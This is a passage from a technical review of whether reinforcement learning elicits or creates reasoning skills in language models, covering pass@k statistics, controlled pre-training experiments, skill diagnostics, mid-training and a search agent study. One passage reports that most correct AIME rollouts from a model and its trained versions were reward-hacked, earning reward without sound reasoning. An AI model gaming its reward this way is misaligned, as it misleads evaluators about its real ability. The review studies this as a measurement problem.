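A model can fail at a sequence of operations because it has never learned one of them, or because it has learned them all but never combines them. Either way, the pass rate is zero. The two failures need different remedies, but they are hard to tell apart in most language models because researchers don't know exactly what the pre-training data covered. Some have therefore trained models on data they control completely, so that they know which skills each model has.

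### Controlling the pre-training

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic problems. Each problem starts as a network of quantities linked by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and a template turns it into a story about zoos, schools or a film festival. In a zoo story, the number of lions in one place might depend on the number of elephants in another. The number of operations sets the difficulty.

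Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The team then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. In the tests, a solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, so a lucky final answer did not count.

| Operations in test problem | Base model's pass@128 | Effect of RL on pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
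| 2–10 | Close to 100% | None, whichever range RL used |
| 11–14 | Above zero | Rises after RL on 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 | Close to zero | Rises to about 23% after RL on 11–14 operations |

The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%. On problems within the pre-training range, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, so it only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

The training problems mattered as much as the test problems. When RL used problems with 17 to 20 operations, the training reward stayed flat, as expected when nearly every group is all-fail. The reward also levelled off on problems with 7 to 10 operations, where the model had little left to learn. It rose substantially only in the two ranges between these.

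Zhang and colleagues call those middle ranges the model's edge of competence. They recommend choosing RL problems that the model fails in a single attempt but solves at least once in many attempts. They also recommend repeating the selection during training, because the edge moves as the model improves. The edge also depends on how many attempts the model gets.

Like Yuan and colleagues, they argue that the two sides of the dispute over elicitation tested different kinds of problem. One side used mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers well, and the other mostly used artificial tasks that pre-training hardly covers. The experiment supports this, since the same RL run left pass@128 unchanged on short problems and raised it on long ones. But the base model may have been able to solve some of the longest problems too rarely for 128 attempts to show it.

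In another experiment, the team always ran RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations and varied the share of harder problems in pre-training. RL helped most when these harder problems made up 20% of the pre-training data, raising pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 percentage points. The reward hardly rose during RL when pre-training included almost none of them. With a much larger share, the base model started out better and RL added less.

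### How much exposure a new setting needs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether RL can carry a skill into an unfamiliar setting. Most of the pre-training data was zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. School problems, all with just two operations, made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems, with 2 to 20 operations in each.

When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the model didn't learn to solve them during RL. With 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations. The largest improvement in pass@128 was 60%.

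The likely reason is that the model with 1% exposure could already solve the simplest school problems. RL could reward those solutions, and the model could then work up to longer problems, as in a curriculum. If a model can't handle the vocabulary and hidden assumptions of school problems, RL has no correct solutions to reward, even if the model does arithmetic well in problems about zoos.

The 1% figure is not a general threshold, because it matters which examples pre-training includes, as well as how many. If the shares are counted in tokens, 1% of this data is 100 million tokens and 0.1% is 10 million, which was too few school problems for this small model. In a related experiment, however, 0.1% was enough when the school problems covered the full range of 2 to 20 operations. The model then improved on school problems even when RL used only zoo problems.

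If pre-training covered only the simplest problems in a new setting, the RL data must also include problems from that setting. RL on the model with 1% exposure barely improved its results on school problems when they made up 1% or less of the RL data. When they made up 10%, pass@128 rose by more than 76 points.

### Two measurements to take before RL

Developers usually can't redo pre-training to find out what a model lacks, but they can test the base model. In *Primitives and Paths*, Anqi Qu proposes two measurements to take before an RL run.

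One question is whether the base model can produce complete solutions. This is the effective support discussed in earlier sections, and Qu estimates it by pass@k at the largest k the budget allows.

The other is whether each atomic skill works alone. The tester breaks a known solution into steps, gives the model the correct result so far, tells it which operation to do next and records how often it succeeds. The score for the whole problem is the lowest of these success rates:

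coverage = min(q₁, q₂, …, q_m),

where q_j is the success rate on step j. If a solution needs three skills that work 99%, 95% and 40% of the time, its coverage is 40%, because the weakest skill can block the whole solution.

Together, the measurements suggest what is wrong and what to do about it:

| Complete solutions appear | Every skill works alone | Qu's name for the case | Suggested response |
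|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Amplification | Ordinary RL |
| No | Yes | Composition-limited | Worked examples of combinations, a curriculum, partial solutions or partial credit |
| No | No | Acquisition-limited | Teach the missing skill with supervised training before or alongside RL |
| Yes | No | Diagnostic mismatch | Read the successful solutions and check the tests |

The last case is odd because a model shouldn't be able to solve a problem without the skills it requires. The model may have used a different method, memorised the answer or taken a shortcut, or the skill tests may be faulty.

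Both measurements are continuous, so the boundaries between the cases depend on the task, the algorithm and the number of rollouts. Qu has no principled way to set the boundaries yet, but recommends fixing them before the RL run so that the run's outcome can't influence the diagnosis.

A third test helps show where in a solution the difficulty lies. The tester supplies the first t steps of a correct solution and measures H(t), the chance that the model completes the rest. The benefit of that help is H(t) − H(0). Suppose a model never solves a five-step problem alone, but finishes it 60% of the time after seeing the first two steps. It can evidently do the last three steps in a row, so the obstacle is in the first two. It could still be a missing skill, because the supplied steps may have included the one operation the model can't do. The separate skill tests are needed to rule this out.

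### Models that know every part and learn nothing

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 12345, F gives 23451, and G then gives 53451. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and the checker verified every intermediate string.

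The base models were versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Some had learned only F through supervised training, while others had learned both operations separately. Some of each kind then saw 100 or 300 worked examples that mixed the two. Every version went through the same 150 GRPO updates, repeated with three random seeds. This table gives pass@1 on 150 new problems before and after RL:

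| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 mixed examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

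The models in the fourth row could do F and G almost perfectly when asked for them separately, but none solved any of the 150 mixed problems in 64 attempts each. Two of the three were still at zero after RL. Their skill at F and G didn't help, because they never produced a complete solution for RL to reward.

Gemma is not an exception, although it solved none of the test problems in 9,600 attempts before RL. Its training logs show that it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, there is about a 64% chance that all 9,600 test attempts would fail. RL could therefore build on a few solutions that did not appear in the test. Sampling the training problems is a better way to predict whether RL will start than sampling the test problems.

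The 18 starting models fit this pattern well. Nine solved at least one test problem before RL, and all nine improved. Of the other nine, only Gemma improved. Knowing whether a model could already solve a test problem was therefore enough to predict 17 of the 18 outcomes. Qu accepts that the experiments don't yet show that testing the skills separately improves the prediction.

The skill tests seem more useful for choosing what to teach. A hundred mixed examples were enough for the models that knew both operations to start succeeding, but not for the models that knew only F, which needed 300 to reach a success rate of even 0.1% to 0.5%.

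The same experiment exposed a weakness in the skill tests. After 300 mixed examples, the models that had started with F alone used G correctly in some of their complete solutions, but they still failed at least 99% of the time when asked to do G alone. A low score on a skill test may therefore mean only that the model was never trained on the skill in that form.

### A warm-up made from the model's own steps

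Worked examples of combinations usually have to come from a person, a program or a stronger model. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can produce them itself if someone breaks the task into steps.

Another study used a task like Yuan and colleagues' string transformations, but with 21 functions and a much smaller model of 14.2 million parameters. The model first learned single functions and pairs of functions. In problems with four or five functions, it had to write the result of each step as well as the final string.

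To make each training example, a program prompted the model for one step at a time and inserted each answer into the next prompt. The program then joined the answers into a full solution, without running any function or correcting any mistake. The team fine-tuned the model on 512 of these solutions in a warm-up of 24 updates, then ran GRPO with an outcome reward. Unlike rejection fine-tuning, this method doesn't require the model to have solved a whole problem in one attempt.

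For comparison, the team ran RL without the warm-up on twice the budget of generated tokens. They also tested a harder kind of task in which Qwen3.5-2B had to write Python programs that apply three functions in order. The table gives accuracy on new problems:

| Task | RL alone | Warm-up alone | Warm-up, then RL | Base model, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four string functions | below 3% | 38.7% | 50.1% | 85.4% |
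| Four functions that keep the length the same | below 3% | 47.5% | 61.7% | 90.0% |
| Five string functions | 0% | 11.5% | 19.2% | 77.3% |
| Three Python functions | 54.3% | 22.1% | 55.6% | 92.2% |

On problems with five string functions, RL alone never sampled a correct solution. The warm-up made successes common enough for RL to work, even though only 77% of its examples had the right final answer. On the Python task, the base model already solved 3.3% of problems before RL, so the warm-up mainly saved compute. This difference fits the diagnosis, because a warm-up can be decisive only when the model would otherwise never sample a complete solution.

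Most of the improvement on the string tasks came from the warm-up. With four functions, the warm-up raised accuracy from 0.2% to 38.7%, and RL added about 11 points. The trained model was still much less accurate than the base model given one step at a time. If a developer can split the task into steps during use, doing so may work better than any of the training, though each step requires a separate model call.

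The method depends on reliable skills, because mistakes add up. Shin and colleagues studied repeated self-training without RL on a route-finding task, where the model learned to cross a chain of connected rooms from its own routes through single rooms. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached 80.9% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%.

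The rule for joining the steps can also be wrong. To add 1160 and 2245, the model could add 11 to 22 and 60 to 45 as separate blocks, but joining the answers gives 33105 instead of 3405. Accuracy on sums with 8 to 23 digits ended at 33.5% when the team kept such examples, but reached 93.7% when they removed every example with a carry between blocks.

A further experiment suggests that a model can learn to combine some of its skills without becoming equally good at combining the rest. Qwen3.5-2B learned 119 text-processing commands separately, then trained on sequences it had assembled from 89 of them. At first, much of its failure to combine commands came from stopping early, as it answered about 70% of multi-step requests with just one command. After three rounds of training, it got 88% of new sequences right when they used the 89 commands, but only 46% when they used the other 30, which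 it could still write correctly on their own.

### Teaching the missing skills in mid-training

When the base model lacks a skill, developers often add it in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training. The model usually still learns by predicting the next token, but on a narrower and more carefully chosen mixture of data. Microsoft AI (2026) emphasised science, mathematics and programming in the mid-training of MAI-Thinking-1 to prepare it for RL on reasoning.

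Mid-training can produce large gains before RL begins. In IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power*, Granite-3.3-8B solved 16.9% of a set of competition mathematics problems before mid-training and 75.5% after it. RL then raised the score to 79.5%. Mid-training also lengthened the average response from 120 tokens to 2,254, so some of the gain probably came from learning to write out the reasoning rather than from new mathematical skills.

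Mid-training may also help explain why models respond so differently to the same RL. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that Qwen models improve much more under RL than Llama models, and that Llama models nearly catch up after mid-training on structured reasoning. Many of the experiments use Qwen models, so their results may not hold for models trained differently before RL.

To compare mid-training with RL fairly, Zhang and colleagues converted the cost of RL into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

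T = (5/3) × N × r × L,

where N is the number of RL problems, r the number of rollouts for each and L the length of a rollout including its prompt. With 6 rollouts of 2,048 tokens, one RL problem costs as much as 20,480 tokens of mid-training. A budget of about a billion tokens therefore pays for RL on only 51,200 problems.

They divided the same token budget between mid-training and RL in different proportions, using mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations for both stages. Using 80% for mid-training and 20% for RL gave the best pass@1 on new problems of that length. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, 20% mid-training and 80% RL gave the best pass@1. Combining the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8% on these longer problems. With budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more, however, RL alone had the highest pass@128 on them.

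In this experiment, mid-training prepared the model with less compute, but enough RL could replace it because the base model already knew the operations and solved some of the training problems. The comparison also favored mid-training, which used complete worked solutions while RL used only a reward. In the school problems, the model lacked even the basics, so RL had no successes to learn from.

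### Telling a missing skill from a missing combination

Sampling complete solutions shows whether RL can start. If none of them is correct, testing each skill the task requires separately shows why. The model needs examples of any skill it lacks, but if it has them all, it needs help producing its first correct solutions.

For the star graphs, a tester could ask the model for the node that follows a given node on a branch, then for the path from a tip back to the centre. If it nearly always got these right, the difficulty would be doing many such steps in a row. Smaller graphs would then be a sensible remedy, and they did work. For the Manufactoria family that stayed at zero, the tester could ask for a program that moves colours from the front of the tape to the back, and separately for one that stops at a yellow marker. A model that could write neither would need to learn both first, and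 partial credit for whole programs would be a poor way to teach them.

The diagnosis is less dependable for ordinary mathematics, where a problem can have several solutions that each require different skills. Choosing the right idea is often the hardest part, and a test that specifies the next operation removes that difficulty. The list of skills can also be incomplete. OMEGA's polynomial problems, for example, require a fact that neither of the separate skills includes, so a researcher who tested those two skills would wrongly conclude that the model only had to combine what it knew.

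When the skill tests are in doubt, worked examples of whole solutions are the safer choice, because they can teach a missing skill and how to combine it with others at the same time. Qu's models that had never learned G separately eventually learned to use it from such examples, but they needed more of them than the models that already knew both operations. Even after RL, they solved fewer than half of the problems.

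## Does success after a zero pass rate show that RL created the skill?

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of the HAS puzzles in 128 attempts per puzzle. After a warm-up with partial credit, followed by further RL, it solved essentially all of them. Sun and colleagues conclude that RL can discover strategies the base model could not execute. This conclusion holds only if the base model lacked the skill, which zero successes only partly establish, and if RL supplied it rather than some other part of the training.

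### How much a count of zero rules out

The 95% upper bound on a model's success rate is the rate at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

*REIN* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain from questions beyond them, applies this formula to a single training group. Even at the weaker 90% confidence level, 16 failures allow a success rate of up to 13.4%. At 95%, the bounds are:

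| Failures in a row | Upper bound on success rate | One success in about |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 6 attempts |
| 128 | 2.3% | 43 attempts |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 340 attempts |
| 12,800 | 0.023% | 4,300 attempts |
| 345,600 | 0.00087% | 115,000 attempts |

128 failures on any one HAS puzzle are consistent with a success rate as high as 2.3%. Pooling the 100 test puzzles gives 12,800 failures, which lowers the bound on the average rate to about 0.02%. This bound holds even if some puzzles are harder than others, but one puzzle could still have a rate of 2.3% if the other 99 were at zero.

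The pooled bound is also little evidence about puzzles outside the test. If the model could easily solve 3% of all HAS puzzles, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 5% of the time, while the 742 training puzzles would include about 22. Something similar happened with Gemma in Qu's experiment, so the relevant evidence is the base model's attempts at the training problems.

A zero pass rate is even weaker evidence that the model can't solve a problem if the problem was selected for that zero. The bound applies to a problem chosen before anyone samples it, but many researchers test a large collection and keep the problems with no successes. If 1,000 problems each had a success rate of 2.3%, about 50 would have no successes in 128 samples by chance. The effect is much larger with small training groups. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*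 (2026) considers a problem that the model solves 5% of the time. The model would fail all eight rollouts about two-thirds of the time, but would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256. A second, independent sample after the screening removes this bias.

### Training makes far more attempts than the test

At 768 rollouts per step, the 450 steps before the sudden rise on HAS contained 345,600 attempts. If the base model solves the task once in 100,000 attempts, that many attempts should produce about three solutions, with only a 3% chance of producing none. If its true rate were at the pooled bound of 0.02%, they would produce about 80 correct programs, even though the model solved none in testing.

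Those 450 steps started from the warmed-up model, so they don't show what the base model would have done. The run that used the outcome reward from the beginning is more informative. Sun and colleagues used no KL penalty, so a group in which every attempt failed left the weights essentially unchanged. Until its first success, such a run is therefore repeated sampling from the base model. If the run went 450 steps without a success, it would lower the upper bound on the base model's pass rate to about one in 115,000, about 27 times lower than the bound from the test. The run also tests elicitation directly, because it differs from the successful run only in its reward.

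The strength of this control depends on how long it ran. Sun and colleagues plot it as a flat curve, but their text doesn't give its length. Their default settings stop a run after a million rollouts, or about 1,300 steps. A million failures would put the success rate below about one in 330,000. If the run stopped after 100 steps, the bound would be only one in 26,000. The comparison would also be unfair, because the successful run had at least 550 steps before its curve rose.

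A curve can also look flat when the model has had a few successes. One or two correct programs among hundreds of thousands would be too few to see on a graph, and the updates they caused might be too small to produce more. Counting the successes in the training log would show whether this happened.

Even a long control can't exclude a pass rate of one in a million. But a group that has the compute for the training could also sample the base model about a million times. At the speed of Sun and colleagues' runs, that would take about four days, and probably less without the training updates.

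### Other reasons a capable model can score zero

A short token limit can hide a skill. If a model needs 6,000 tokens to solve a problem and the limit is 4,096, every attempt will fail. Training that shortens its answers could then let it succeed without teaching it a new procedure. This seems unlikely to explain HAS, where the limit was 10,192 tokens and the failed attempt that Sun and colleagues print is a small fraction of that length.

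A more serious possibility is that the base model failed because the format was unfamiliar. The printed attempt had faulty logic as well as missing keywords, so correcting the syntax would not have fixed it. But we can't tell from one example how often the base model designed the right machine and wrote it down incorrectly. The prompt's only complete program has a single puller, so it gives little guidance on connecting several. Some of the early gain from partial credit may have come from learning to write valid programs. Sun and colleagues could check this by automatically adding missing keywords to the base model's 12,800 programs and rerunning the tests.

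Using the same prompt for both models can favour the trained one, because RL has adapted it to that prompt. Yue and colleagues used the same prompt for both models in each pair, and the base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical responses. A better comparison would also include a prompt chosen to suit the base model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) includes a very simple version of this control, a base model with just the word "Alright" added. If adding one word recovers much of the gain from RL, that part of the gain did not come from a new skill.

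Guessing causes the opposite error by making a model appear to have a skill it lacks. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have about a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) checked the reasoning in 239 rollouts with correct answers and classed 96.7% as reward-hacked, meaning they earned the reward without a sound solution. The problem affected the base model, Mathstral-7B, and every trained version. The paper reports higher pass@k on recent AIME problems as evidence that RL expanded the model's abilities, but its own check makes that evidence hard to interpret.

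Correct guesses might make a trained model seem to have a new skill, or make a base model seem to catch up at large k when it can't solve the problems. Wen et al. (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, judge models by whether both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They find that RL encourages correct reasoning from early in training and substantially improves its quality.

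This weakens but doesn't refute the case that RL only makes existing solutions more common. When Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the AIME problems that each model rarely solved, they found sound reasoning for five of six problems from the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and four of six from the RL-trained model. This tiny sample shows no sign that the base model depended more on luck.

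### Information from outside the model

Even if the base model lacked the skill, training may have supplied more than a reward for success, because graded scores, guided prefixes and well-chosen easier problems all carry information from outside the model.

Li and Liu accept that RL can help create a capability, but they object to crediting RL as such. They distinguish reweighting rare behaviours from what they call barrier-crossing discovery, in which the training system exposes and selects attempts that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. The reward matters in both cases, but in the second it works only because something other than the reward has changed which attempts the model makes.

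HAS fits this description well. GRPO failed with either reward on its own and succeeded only when partial credit came before the outcome reward, so the algorithm alone can't explain the success. But the test scores contained no solution, and the model had to write every program itself. This is stronger evidence that RL discovered the skill than success after training on solution prefixes, where the difficult step may come from the person who wrote the solution.

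Giving the base model similar help without changing its weights is one way to judge how much the training added. For HAS, the prompt could include a correct program for a different pattern, or a list of the tests that the previous attempt failed. If the base model then solved new puzzles, it would already have had most of the skill, and training would mainly have removed the need for help. If it still failed after many attempts, the case that training created the skill would be much stronger.

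### A search agent that gained five problems and lost one

Zhai and colleagues make one of the most direct claims that RL enlarges the set of problems a model can solve. Their agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers questions by searching ten paragraphs, two of which contain the evidence. Some questions compare two things, so the agent can look up each one separately. Others require chained searches. For example, the agent has to find out who directed a film before it can look up the director's nationality.

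More attempts can't always make up for too few searches, so Zhai and colleagues extend pass@k to PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each can use up to T rounds of search. Most of the chained questions, however, could be answered with a single search. With 64 attempts per question, the base agent answered 67 of 100 when limited to one search per attempt and 77 when allowed up to five.

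Zhai and colleagues trained the agent for 1,000 steps of GRPO on 200 questions, half of each type, with an outcome reward and eight rollouts per question. They fine-tuned another copy on worked demonstrations for the same 200 questions. Mathematics problems, which neither copy trained on and which allowed no searching, served as a control. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each agent solved at least once in 64 attempts, and how many it gained and lost compared with the base agent:

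| Test problems | Base | RL | RL gained / lost | Supervised | Supervised gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (control) | 84 | 84 | 3 / 3 | 89 | 5 / 0 |
| Separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 / 1 | 85 | 5 / 2 |
| Chained searches | 77 | 81 | 5 / 1 | 73 | 3 / 7 |

Zhai and colleagues describe the result on chained searches as a substantial expansion, but a sign test gives p ≈ 0.22. If training made no difference, each problem that only one of the two agents solved would be equally likely to favour either agent. Six such problems would then split at least as unevenly as the observed 5 to 1 by chance 14 times in 64.

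The control supports the same conclusion. The base and RL agents had different results on six mathematics problems, the same number as on the chained searches, although nobody had trained the agent on mathematics. The supervised agent gained five mathematics problems and lost none (p ≈ 0.06). By this test, the evidence that search demonstrations taught the agent mathematics is stronger than the evidence that RL taught it chained searches.

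The two kinds of search question together had 10 gains and 2 losses (p ≈ 0.04), which is reasonable evidence that RL helped a little with searching in general. But each kind had 5 gains and 1 loss, so the counts don't support Zhai and colleagues' claim that the expansion is specific to chained searches.

These counts are unstable across versions of the trained agent. After 850 steps, the agent solved 78 of the chained questions, one more than the base agent, and after 1,000 steps it solved 81. A variant with a bonus for exploring new paragraphs also solved 78, including four that the base agent missed, but it failed three that the base agent solved. A memory conflict ended that variant's training early.

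Zhai and colleagues report confidence intervals, but their method can't capture the main uncertainty. They simulate another 64 attempts at each problem using its observed success rate. A problem with no successes has an observed rate of zero, so it stays unsolved in every simulation, although 64 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 4.6%. Even without this uncertainty, the intervals for chained searches overlap, at 2 to 8 problems gained and 1 to 5 lost. The simulations also reuse the same 100 problems, so the intervals don't reflect how much the result might change with a different 100.

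RL did better than supervised training on chained searches. Nine questions were solved only by the RL agent and one only by the supervised agent (p ≈ 0.02). But part of this gap comes from the supervised agent getting worse with training, and the comparison was uneven. RL sampled 16,000 attempts over about 55 hours, while supervised training made three passes through 200 demonstrations in about 12 minutes. The demonstrations followed a fixed template and searched for the exact titles of the right paragraphs. After training, the supervised agent used about 15 different search sequences in 64 attempts at a question, compared with 40 for the base agent. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gap to RL's self-directed exploration, but narrow demonstrations could explain it too.

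### Expansion by reweighting

The RL agent was slightly worse than the base agent on a single attempt at the chained questions (33.5% against 36.3%) and overtook it at about four attempts. Zhai and colleagues take the widening lead as a sign of new capability, since a model that had only become more reliable should lead most when given few attempts. But greater variety would produce the same pattern, because varied attempts solve more problems when the agent gets many tries. The RL agent used about 45 different search sequences per question, a little more than the base agent's 40. The base agent might have done as well at a higher temperature, but Zhai and colleagues tested only one setting.

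Their own analysis of how the agent changed also favours elicitation. The base agent assigned fairly high probabilities to the RL agent's search queries and somewhat lower ones to its reasoning about the results. On the five newly solved questions, the base agent usually made a sensible first search but then repeated the question, searched too narrowly or picked the wrong name from the paragraph. The RL agent began with nearly the same search and copied the right name into its next search.

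Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL reweighted strategies the base agent already had, without meaningfully adding to them. They say this can make more problems solvable only if the base agent already uses a suitable strategy occasionally. But their formal definition of expansion requires solving a problem that the base agent can't solve in any number of attempts, which reweighting can't achieve. Reweighting can raise the number of successes in 64 attempts from zero to a few by eliciting a rare behaviour.

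### An experiment that could separate the accounts

A better experiment would use a model whose training data the researchers know. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pre-train a small transformer on chains of simple symbol replacements, then train it with RL that rewards only the final answer. They can check every replacement the model makes, so they can tell a new strategy from a lucky answer. With an ordinary language model, an invented task such as HAS is the closest substitute.

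Before training, the researchers would sample the base model on the training problems at least as many times as the RL run will. They would try several prompts and temperatures, allow long answers, and record how many attempts failed because of format or length. For a run like the one on HAS, this would take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

They could also look for rare solutions without waiting for the base model to produce one. Once RL has trained a model that solves the problem, the base model can score that model's correct solutions. Let ρ be the average, over those solutions, of the log-probability under the trained model minus the log-probability under the base model. The inequality that limits the value of hints also applies here:

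base model's success rate ≥ trained model's success rate × exp(−ρ).

If the trained model nearly always succeeds and ρ is 8, the base model must already succeed on average at least once in about 3,000 attempts, even if it failed 128 times in a row. A large ρ is inconclusive because the base model may have other ways to solve the problem. The test can therefore show that RL elicited an existing skill, but it can't prove that a skill is new. It must use probabilities computed before any top-p truncation.

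Yue and colleagues ran a similar check on two AIME problems using perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged per token. Under the base model, the RL-trained model's answers had perplexities no higher than those of many of the base model's own answers. But averaging over tokens can hide a single decisive step that the base model was very unlikely to produce. In a 1,000-token answer, one token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, but adds almost 14 to the total that ρ measures.

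The RL run itself needs a control that uses only the outcome reward, runs for the same number of steps and counts every success. If the main run uses partial credit, a second control could shuffle the scores among the failed programs in each group. The rewards would vary as much as before but no longer indicate which of these programs was better. If the model still learned, the graded scores would not have been guiding it towards the solution. Repeating the runs with several random seeds would show whether either result was luck.

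To measure what the model learned, researchers would test it on new problems that need the same procedure and on problems that combine that procedure with something else. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote each solution should read a random sample of the successes. Qu recommends reporting what share of them are false, so readers can correct pass@k for guessing. This checking is less necessary for code with thorough tests, because the program is itself the procedure.

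Models should be compared on the same problems, and those problems should be treated as a sample. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* does this by resampling the problems 10,000 times and recalculating the difference each time. In one of its comparisons with a base model, a lead of 5.86 points at pass@256 had a 95% interval from −0.33 to 10.71, so the gap could be chance. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) provides software for such paired tests and for calculating in advance how many problems a study needs. For Zhai and colleagues' chained searches, p would have fallen to about 0.04 with 200 questions and the same proportions of gains and losses.

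As a last comparison, the researchers would fine-tune fresh copies of the base model on 10, 100 and 1,000 of the RL-trained model's correct solutions, then test them on the new problems. If ten examples were enough, the base model probably had the skill already and needed only to learn when to use it. If it took 1,000, the model probably had more to learn, as Qu's models did when they lacked one of the two digit operations. If the fine-tuned copies eventually matched the RL-trained model, RL's particular contribution would have been to find the solutions, since supervised training could teach the skill from them.
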